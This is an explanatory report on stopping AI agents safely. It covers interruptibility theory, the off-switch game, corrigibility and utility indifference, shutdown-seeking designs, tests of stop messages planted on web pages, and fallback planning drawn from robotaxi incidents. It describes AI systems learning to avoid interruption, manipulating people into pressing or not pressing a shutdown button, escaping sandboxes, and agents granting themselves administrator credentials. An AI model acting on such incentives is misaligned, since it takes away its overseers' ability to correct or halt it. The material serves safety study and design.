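A system that never plans around its off switch can still learn to avoid interruptions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, staff shut it down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. An outdoor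 trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the staff did not intend.

Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would not be a safe fix, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if Larkmoor's staff mostly interrupted risky tasks that were going wrong, the remaining records would show risky tasks going well.

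Their own solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, instead of as something that the world does to the agent. An interruption has three parts. A rule, I, determines when to interrupt, for instance when an operator sends a signal. An interruption policy determines what the agent does then, such as standing still. A number θ, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the agent actually switches to the interruption policy when the rule calls for it. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, its overall behaviour is a mixture:

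θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × π

An agent is safely interruptible if its policy still approaches the best one for a world without further interruptions, even as the probability that an interruption takes effect rises towards 1. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any policy the agent is made to follow while interrupted. Interruptions may change what the agent does at the time, but they must not permanently distort what it learns about the task.

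Whether an algorithm meets this definition can depend on one term in its calculations. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. With r for the immediate reward, γ for the discount on later rewards, and s′ and a′ for the next situation and action, the targets are:

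- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any available action
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action the agent actually takes next

Suppose there is no immediate reward, γ is 0.9, the best next action is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9 whether or not someone interrupts. Sarsa's target is 9 after an uninterrupted step and 0 after an interrupted one. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 4.5, and the agent will prefer any alternative worth more than that. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible without modification, but Sarsa is not. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by calculating its target from an action its ordinary policy would have chosen, instead of the action the interruption forced.

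The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so θ must stay below 1 and the agent sometimes ignores an order to stop. One permitted schedule sets θ at 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of orders after a million steps. A smaller c would lower that percentage, and an operator who kept the button pressed would soon succeed because the agent chooses at random again at every step whether to obey. Even so, an operator should not rely on this mechanism alone.

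The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent faces a finite set of situations and can always get from any one to any other, so it can never make an irreversible mistake. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for a much larger class of environments, but only for an idealised learner that no real computer could run. This counts against the view that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist interruption. However, they say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe to interrupt. Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses policy-search methods, so Larkmoor could not assume that the guarantee covers its agent.

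### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions, but it does not give an agent that understands its off switch a reason to leave the switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) looked for such a reason in the agent's uncertainty about what people want.

The game has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It tries to do what is best for the human, but it does not know U, whereas the human does. The robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which has a value of zero. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive, so the robot's options have these expected values:

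- act immediately: E[U]
- switch itself off: 0
- propose the action and wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, because the decision gives the robot information about whether the action is a good idea. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action's utility, U, could be either positive or negative.

Suppose Larkmoor's agent proposes a software update that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Installing it immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent defers to an engineer who always judges correctly, the update goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch working.

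Real engineers make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the update is good or bad, deferring yields 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. Deferring is therefore better than acting if e is below one third, but not otherwise. If the agent were certain the update was good, acting would yield 10 and deferring 10(1 − e), so any chance of error would be a reason to bypass the engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

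Their own model of error is more realistic than a fixed rate, because it has the human err mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × R − |μ| × P

where P is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and R measures how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises. Uncertainty and a responsive human favour deferring. A robot that already has a strong opinion loses more each time the human overrules it.

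The published game also assumes that switching off costs nothing. This section adds a shutdown cost, c, which is not in the paper. With an engineer who never errs, deferring in the update example then yields 8 − 0.2c, because the agent is still switched off in one case out of five. Acting yields 4, so the advantage of deferring shrinks as c grows and disappears at c = 20. Above 20, stopping the bad update would do more harm than letting it through, so a perfect engineer would allow it, and deferring would yield the same 4 as acting.

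Error and shutdown cost also increase each other's effect. With both in the model, deferring yields 8 − 12e − 0.2c − 0.6ec. At a shutdown cost of 10, deferring is the better choice only if the engineer's error rate is below one in nine, instead of one in three. An operator who makes shutdown less harmful, for instance by keeping a fallback ready, therefore also gives this kind of agent a stronger reason to accept it.

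The argument depends on the agent having the right amount of doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

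Making an agent uncertain will not help it accept interruption if its designers were wrong about what it should be uncertain of. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The agent might treat their displeasure as useful evidence about which drugs satisfy people most, and still resist their attempts to stop it from drugging people.

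### Corrigibility and the balanced button

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats preventing a system from learning to avoid interruptions as one part of the larger problem of corrigibility.

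Soares and colleagues study a simplified version of corrigibility by asking what goal would make an ideal planner respect a shutdown button. The planner should do its normal job until someone presses the button, and then shut down. It should have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and it should ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button.

The natural design gives the system one score for doing its normal job and another for shutting down when someone presses the stop button. The shutdown score is hard to set correctly. If the system expects 100 points from its normal job and 10 from a shutdown, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If a shutdown earns 200, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Equal scores remove both incentives, but only until the score the system expects from its normal job changes.

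Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed an approach to this problem. He pictured a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that cared about the outcome would try to gain control of the detonator or the person, so he considered making it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the system receives a correction, f, on top of its shutdown score whenever someone presses the button:

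f = (expected normal score without a press) − (expected shutdown score after a press)

The system's expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it would not give up even a small part of it to change the odds of a press.

Unfortunately, the system would not make even a small effort to keep the button working, either. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines respond to the button would take a little extra work. If it skips this work, its expected shutdown score falls, but the correction rises by the same amount, so it has no reason to make the effort. Larkmoor would face a similar problem if its agent delegated work to programs that did not obey the stop command.

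The correction also makes the system plan as though nobody will press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Heads is then the only outcome without a press, so its expected score is 10. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it removes tails from the calculation. A system that could not reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

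*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines a later method, causal indifference, that corrects part of this problem. The system plans both for receiving the shutdown order and for not receiving it, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to keep its sub-agents stoppable but no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to give the order.

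In 2015 Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had a satisfactory solution, and they doubted that a simple combination of the two scores could provide one. Effort spent on remaining stoppable can also take away from the system's normal job, so the system needs guidance on how much effort is enough. A system told to remain stoppable no matter what might waste its resources checking the button again and again. Soares and colleagues stressed that they were using the button to understand incentives and did not expect anyone to install this design in a real machine.

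### Why obeying the order is not enough

An agent can obey every shutdown order and still leave people with no good way to stop it. Suppose Larkmoor's agent has assigned hospital beds for so long that nobody else knows how, and it starts making bad assignments. Leaving it on for the night would do harm valued at −5, but switching it off would leave the wards without any assignments, a worse outcome valued at −8. A sensible manager would not order a shutdown, so the agent would keep running without disobeying anyone.

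Carey and Everitt address this loophole with a property that they call shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down, including any sub-agents.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse in expectation than stopping. The agent must ensure this, which rules out avoiding a shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding information.
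- Caution: shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

They prove that a system meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that its overall expected value to the human is at least zero. The vigilant human orders a stop whenever continuing would be worse, and the system obeys, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore never worse on average than always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected value of at least zero. The bed-assigning agent fails the caution condition, so every option left to the manager is bad, even though the agent is obedient and the manager is well informed.

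Carey and Everitt define these conditions by the system's behavior and its consequences, so people can test for them without knowing what goes on inside the system. This makes the definition more practical for an operator than one based on the system's intentions. It also makes caution partly the operator's responsibility. A hospital that kept staff able to assign beds could make the same agent meet that condition without changing the model.

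Vigilance is harder to guarantee. Somebody must supervise the agent constantly, and the proof holds only if they are certain to be vigilant. A human could meet this requirement by always ordering a shutdown, but then the system would be useless. The definition also permits some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result was good.

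Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that guarantees shutdown instructability, provided that some policy can meet all three conditions. It searches for the most useful policy among those that do. But the designer must specify how valuable each outcome would be to the human, and a designer who could do that would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt recognise this problem and suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. Nobody has shown that these approximations are close enough to preserve the guarantee.

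### Shutdown as the goal

If almost every goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, designers could try making shutdown the goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such an AI would act as a tripwire, shutting itself down instead of harming people if it worked out how to escape human control. Conitzer develops the idea into a "shutdown safety valve", named after the valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high.

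The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to be useful. Its developers run it inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments) and put a simple, reliable shutdown button between the inner and outer ones. They make the inner sandbox weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI reach the button. For example, if they worry that it might gain unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can let it out of the inner sandbox when it solves puzzles about what people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating someone. An AI without these abilities cannot reach the button, so its best option is to do useful work.

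Soares and colleagues warned that a shutdown-seeking AI might, if its incentive were strong enough, deliberately cause harm so that people would press the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this objection is not so serious. Conitzer tries to design the button so that the AI can reach it more easily than it can reach any person, but he accepts that the AI might delay its shutdown to prepare for it, or create other AI systems to make sure the shutdown had succeeded.

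He also sets out the conditions under which the valve would guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level that is enough to reach the button. Developers must build and finish testing a system between those two levels before trying anything stronger. That system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building more powerful ones. If all these conditions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous system. The guarantee would fail if capability jumped suddenly, if a model had a dangerous ability that nobody had anticipated, or if training had not given the model the intended goal.

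The last assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because each shutdown would leave the company without a working product. Its managers would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and Conitzer notes that doing so immediately would defeat the purpose of the valve. If the AI took years to reach the button, customers might also have become dependent on it by then. Larkmoor's hospitals could lose their agent without any human having decided to stop it.

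Conitzer presents the valve as one tool among several. It might help with a model far more capable than its developers expected, but it would do little about an ordinary fault, such as an agent sending payments to the wrong account, because a system can make that mistake without being able to escape.

### Asking someone else's agent to stop

Everything so far assumes that whoever wants to stop the agent had some say in its design. A website owner under attack from a stranger's agent had no such say and has no access to its stop path, but does control the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a set of tests for whether text on a page can make an agent abandon a harmful task.

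Lee and colleagues tested agents that browsed replicas of websites in a closed environment. The 550 harmful requests covered eight kinds of misuse, including harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data. The researchers placed a stop message in the second page that each agent opened and recorded whether it stopped immediately, stopped partway through or carried on to the end. They tried ordinary text-only agents, agents that also process images, agents with operator instructions to ignore stop messages, and a model with its safety training removed. They also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to see whether the messages would disrupt legitimate work.

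The researchers compared four kinds of message: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that a program had optimised to provoke refusals, and a message called AutoGuard. They had selected AutoGuard by trial and error on other models, and it was meant to convince the agent that its task was illegitimate. The halt rate in the table excludes agents that refused the task before they saw the message.

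| Message | Harmful tasks halted at once, average across all agents | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

Halt rates varied widely between models. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of harmful tasks when the agent processed images and ran on xAI's Grok-4.3. But the halt rate averaged over all four messages was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Google's Gemma4. When the operator had told the agent to ignore stop messages, as an attacker easily could, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16 percent and the direct command's to 8 percent.

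The model without safety training gave a less expected result. The legal notice halted only 0.2 percent of its tasks, but the direct command halted 36 percent and AutoGuard 39 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing safety training changes how a model responds to its user but has little effect on how it responds to text on web pages. If so, many of these halts show only that the model follows instructions it comes across.

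That would also explain the damage to harmless tasks. Suppose 1,000 agents running on GPT-5.2 visit a website, ten of them are malicious, and all behave as they did in the tests. At its 50 percent rate for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would immediately halt about five of the malicious agents. It would also prevent about 560 of the 990 harmless agents from completing their tasks, which is more than 100 for each malicious agent halted.

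The messages would probably work less well on the open web, where an agent might skip the page or drop the message from the text it processes. The tests made sure that every agent received the message unless it had already refused the task. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they measured whether agents stopped, not whether the harm was prevented. They suggest that website owners limit the messages to pages where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. In the longer term, they would prefer an authenticated channel through which a website could tell visiting agents what they may do, though agents would still have to honour it.

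## Stopping without causing harm at the moment of stopping

An agent can obey a stop order at once and still do harm, because it may be in the middle of something that people depend on. Carey and Everitt's caution condition requires a shutdown to leave people no worse off than they would be under a neutral outcome, but the operator has to work out how to meet it for each task. The operator needs to find out what would happen if the agent stopped at any given moment, and arrange for someone or something else to finish, undo or hold the work.

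### When "off" is not safe

Some systems can simply stop. If Larkmoor halts its coding agent while a programmer is asking about an error message, the programmer loses a little time. Other systems must keep a minimum function while they shut down. A driverless car travelling at 40 miles an hour needs its steering and brakes to come to rest, so cutting the power to its computer would be dangerous. Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it goes to a safe condition when it fails, and "fail-operational" if it has to keep working after a fault. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives driving as an example of a critical task that has to pass to a specialised system after a shutdown, and notes open questions about how to isolate the compromised parts of a system while keeping its critical functions.

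Larkmoor's hospital agent does both kinds of work. Nobody is likely to come to harm if it stops drafting repeat prescriptions for an afternoon, but a patient arriving by ambulance may need a bed within minutes. The minimum function consists of the tasks that would cause harm if left undone until people could take over. If a hospital needs 30 minutes to call in a nurse to assign beds, something has to place the urgent patients who arrive before then.

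A stopped system may also be safe only for a limited time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that driverless taxis idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Once its battery is flat, a waiting car can no longer move out of the way. A shutdown plan should therefore specify how long each safe state lasts and what staff will do before it ends.

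### Finding the safe state for each task

Staff can look for the safe state by working out what a halt after each step of a task would leave behind. At each point they can reverse the task, complete it or hold it where it is. The right choice depends on the task, as invented cases from Larkmoor's customers show.

Suppose the agent is halted just after releasing an $8,000 payment to a builder. The money has left the customer's account, but the builder's bank has not confirmed receiving it. If staff send the payment again, they may pay the builder twice, and if they refund the customer, the customer's bank may lose $8,000. The safe response is to hold the payment, mark it as "unknown" and ask the builder's bank what happened. If the software allowed only "sent" and "not sent", staff would have to guess.

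An unsent referral letter is harder to notice. Suppose a doctor has approved a letter to a heart specialist, and the halt leaves it in the agent's outgoing queue. The record already shows the patient as referred, so nobody has a reason to chase the letter. Sending it is usually safest, because ordinary mail software can deliver the approved text. If the fault might have altered letters, a clerk should first compare them with the approved versions. The hospital could also mark patients as referred only after the specialist's clinic acknowledges the letter, so that staff can notice when one is missing.

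A half-applied code change may leave no good state to stop in. For example, the agent might be halted after updating 40 of an online shop's 100 servers, when the new version stores addresses in a format the old version cannot read. Orders would then succeed or fail depending on which server handled them, and restoring the old version would make the newest addresses unreadable. Staff could send every customer to the 40 updated servers, if those can carry the load and nobody suspects the update. Otherwise they may have to close the shop. The shop would have kept working after a halt at any stage if the programmers had first given every server a version that reads both formats, and only then started using the new format.

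### Preparing tasks for interruption

A checkpoint is a saved record of how far a task has got. If an agent is correcting 1,000 customer records and saves its progress after every 50, a halt leaves up to 50 records whose status is uncertain, or about 25 on average. Saving after every record would leave at most one uncertain, but would slow the work. The checkpoint has to be stored outside the agent so that staff can read it after the halt. Checkpoints also preserve any earlier errors, so staff need to keep older ones in case they have to return to a point before the fault began.

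Designers can make some actions safe to repeat, which programmers call idempotence. Setting a customer's credit limit to $500 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but raising it by $500 twice adds $1,000. A payment becomes safe to repeat if it carries a unique reference and the receiving system ignores any reference it has already processed. Whoever takes over can then resend every payment that may not have gone through. This protection fails if the fallback assigns new references to those payments, or if the receiving system stores references for only 24 hours and the halt lasts three days.

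A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one. Suppose the agent is moving a patient to another ward and is halted after reserving a new bed, calling a porter and releasing the old bed. A recovery program would work backwards, reclaiming the old bed, cancelling the porter and then releasing the new bed. If another patient has already taken the old bed, the first step fails and a person has to decide what to do. The program needs its own credentials because the halt may have revoked the agent's. It should also be simple enough for staff to check in advance.

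Compensation rarely restores everything. A refund does not cancel the overdraft fee a customer paid in the meantime, and a second email cannot make someone forget the first. Designers can reduce the problem by putting the irreversible step as late as possible. If an agent completes all its checks before releasing a payment, staff can safely stop it during most of its run.

### Time to finish or an immediate cut

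An operator can cut the agent off immediately or allow a grace period, in which the agent accepts no new work but may finish what it has started. Finishing a task is better than interrupting it if pH is less than c, where p is the chance that finishing goes wrong, H is the harm if it does, and c is the cost of cleaning up after an interrupted task.

Larkmoor's agent releases 6,000 payments an hour. If each takes six seconds, about ten are in progress at any moment. Suppose that an interrupted payment costs $20 to sort out and a payment to the wrong account costs $5,000. If one payment in a thousand goes to the wrong account, finishing a payment has an expected cost of $5, so letting all ten finish saves about $150. If one in a hundred did, the expected cost would be $50 each and it would be better to stop immediately. The two options cost the same at one error in 250.

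This calculation assumes that the agent does nothing else during the grace period. If it might do other harm at a rate of h per second, a grace period of g seconds for n tasks is worthwhile only if n(c − pH) is greater than hg. Six seconds of grace for the ten payments would be worthwhile if the other harm came to less than $25 a second. But if the agent might be copying passwords, nobody can put a reliable upper limit on h.

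A grace period is too dangerous when staff suspect the agent of working against them, when an intruder may control it, or when the unfinished action is the hazard. In these cases the operator should cut the agent off at once and let separate software or staff deal with the unfinished work. OpenAI's agents issued themselves a new administrator's pass in July 2026, and an agent warned of a coming halt could do the same. Where a grace period is acceptable, a timer outside the agent should end it, and the agent should keep only the credentials it needs to finish.

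### The Cruise car that pulled over

A system can also do harm by trying to reach a safe state. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi braked hard, struck the woman, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. The taxi stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

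Pulling over was a deliberate safety feature. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that after a collision the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it still, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified this crash as a side impact and therefore pulled the car over. The manoeuvre depended on the software interpreting the car's surroundings correctly, just after it had failed to do so.

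The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman thinks safety would have justified waiting briefly for them, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have discouraged designers from making the car wait.

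California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company paused its entire driverless fleet. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was, and that without it the fault could have led to a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Both claims rest on the company's own analysis. Correcting how the software classifies this kind of crash does less than Koopman's proposal to wait, because waiting would also help when the software misreads a crash in some new way.

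### Handing over to a person

Waiting for a person works only if someone is free to answer, and a halt can create hundreds of handovers at once. If Larkmoor's agent stopped with 300 hospital tasks unfinished and five staff spent four minutes on each, the last patient would wait four hours. If 30 of the tasks were urgent and staff could identify them immediately, they could finish those first, in 24 minutes. Each task should therefore arrive with a deadline and a short record of what the agent has done, what remains uncertain and which actions staff must not repeat.

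Waymo, a robotaxi company, ran out of this kind of capacity on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

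In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautioned that this total included stops caused by ordinary traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

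*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city acknowledged that it could not fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

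Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new rides, but Waymo still had to clear its cars from the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may not find that order. Larkmoor could have the same difficulty if one agent's unfinished task held up the work of several others.

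Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. According to SFCTA, Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had increased training for hotline staff and begun ranking problems by priority. It declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car, so it is hard to judge whether the company now has enough staff for a larger emergency.

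The changes did not stop Waymo's cars from getting stuck in other conditions. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how some blocked flooded streets on 18 November 2026 before the company paused its service. The following Monday, Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m. because of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Stopping early loses rides that might have been safe, but cars are easier to park while the roads are clear and remote staff are not overwhelmed.

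### Choosing a fallback

Once the unfinished tasks are safe, a fallback has to take on the new ones. The table uses invented figures to compare three fallbacks for the bank's 6,000 payments an hour: an older model, a rule-based program, and human staff. The last column combines the chance that a fallback is not ready with the chance that it shares the original fault, assuming the two are independent.

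| Fallback | Capacity per hour | Time to take over | Chance it is not ready | Chance it shares the fault | Chance it fails when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6,000 | 5 minutes | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| Fixed rules | 6,000, with 600 held for staff to review | 15 minutes | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Bank staff | 240 | 1 hour | 20% | 1% | 21% |

The older model is the fastest replacement that offers full capacity, but in this example it is also the most likely to fail. It may have learned the same flaw from the same training data, or an attacker's trick may work on both versions. An older model is a reasonable choice when staff know that the latest update caused the fault, but a poor one when they don't know the cause. Larkmoor would also have to keep the older model loaded on servers and check that customers' instructions still work with it.

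Fixed rules are less likely to have the same fault as the model, but they are cruder. If they hold 600 payments an hour for review and the staff can clear 240, the queue grows by 360 an hour. The bank could shorten it by automatically approving small payments to familiar recipients, though this would let some fraud through. The rules would need revising as criminals changed their methods, and a program that nobody has updated for two years may still run but no longer be useful.

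Human staff can deal with cases that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and may no longer know how to do the work. A hospital that has moved its bed managers to other jobs cannot restore their skills in an hour. Staff can also repeat the agent's errors if they rely on the same records. If the agent has been marking occupied beds as free, a nurse working from the same screen will treat them as free too, so the wards may have to count their free beds before staff take over.

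A fallback can also fail because the halt disables it. If the older model uses the same gateway and credentials as the new one, closing the gateway and revoking the credentials stops both. The fallback therefore needs a separate route that the halt leaves open and the faulty agent cannot use. The bank could sensibly start with the fixed rules, then have staff review the most urgent held payments, and bring in the older model only after investigators have ruled out a shared fault. The hospitals might need only enough staff to place emergency patients, while planned admissions wait. How long those admissions can wait depends on losses that grow while the agent stays off.

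### Requiring fallbacks by regulation

An operator may not pay for a good fallback voluntarily, because it receives the revenue from running the system while much of the harm from a catastrophe, or from a sudden halt, would fall on other people. One proposal would therefore have regulators require AI providers to prepare a safe fallback for each important use, much as hospitals must have backup power. The provider would have a tested plan for quickly replacing a dangerous model with a weaker but more trustworthy one, or with a system that does not use AI. For example, if a provider learned that copies of its model were planning a cyberattack, it would move customers who used that model for security to an older one, adapt their prompts to the older model and tighten its own monitoring. The customers would add human experts.

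The main advantage is that a halt does less harm, so people have less reason to delay it. But the comparison with backup power is weaker than it looks. A generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, and a hospital can measure whether it supplies enough. A weaker model does the work differently and may fail on exactly the cases that led customers to adopt the stronger one. In the cyberattack example, the older model would have to defend against its more capable successor. The provider also controls only part of the fallback. Larkmoor can keep an older model ready, but only the hospitals can keep nurses who know how to assign beds.

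A rule requiring fallbacks should apply only where a sudden halt could seriously hurt people, and should divide the duties between the provider and its customers. It should specify the result, such as how many urgent patients a hospital must be able to place without the agent, how soon and for how long, and leave the method to those responsible. Merely requiring every provider to have a fallback would burden companies whose products can safely stop, and a provider could satisfy an inspector with a written plan that failed in a real shutdown. The EU's AI Act already refers to halting certain systems in a "safe state", but a regulator would still have to define that for a hospital ward.

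California requires driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and their cars must leave a zone when local officials close it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies have two minutes to direct their fleets out. Answering a call promptly does not guarantee that anyone can move the car. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records, so they were in force when Waymo's cars blocked flooded streets that November.

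In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should require proof that a company could cope with an earthquake. A comparable requirement for Larkmoor would be to show that all twenty hospitals could place their emergency patients for a full day with every copy of the model switched off.

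## Counting what a shutdown costs

A fallback reduces the harm from a halt but rarely removes it. Somebody still loses work, pays for extra staff or waits longer for treatment. The managers deciding whether to halt need a rough estimate of this harm, and an operator can work out most of it before an emergency, when it has time to ask its customers.

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) included such an estimate in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI systems that they wrote mainly at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They ask developers to work through the situations in which they would have to shut down all or part of a live system. For each one, developers document the consequences for the people involved, for work processes and for the organisation, including extra time and costs, and compare them with the damage that could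 follow from leaving the system on. Besides accidents, these situations could include, for example, a system that discriminates against people in a way nobody can fix immediately. Developers also have to check which other systems and business processes use the functions they might switch off. The catalogue gives no method for quantifying any of this, but the arithmetic is fairly simple.

### A ledger for a two-hour halt

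Larkmoor would start by listing everyone who depends on the agent. A customer list is not enough, because some dependencies are hidden. International Business Times Australia's *When the Cloud Goes Down* gives the example of a company whose sign-in system relies on the same cloud service as its email. A Larkmoor customer might likewise have built the agent into a product it sells to others.

For each group, Larkmoor then estimates how much service the group would lose per hour without a fallback, how much of that the fallback would recover, what emergency staff would cost per hour, and what the group would lose once, however short the halt. The one-off loss is mostly abandoned work. A halt of t hours then costs:

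abandoned work + t × (lost service after fallback + emergency staff)

The table applies this to a two-hour full halt, with invented figures.

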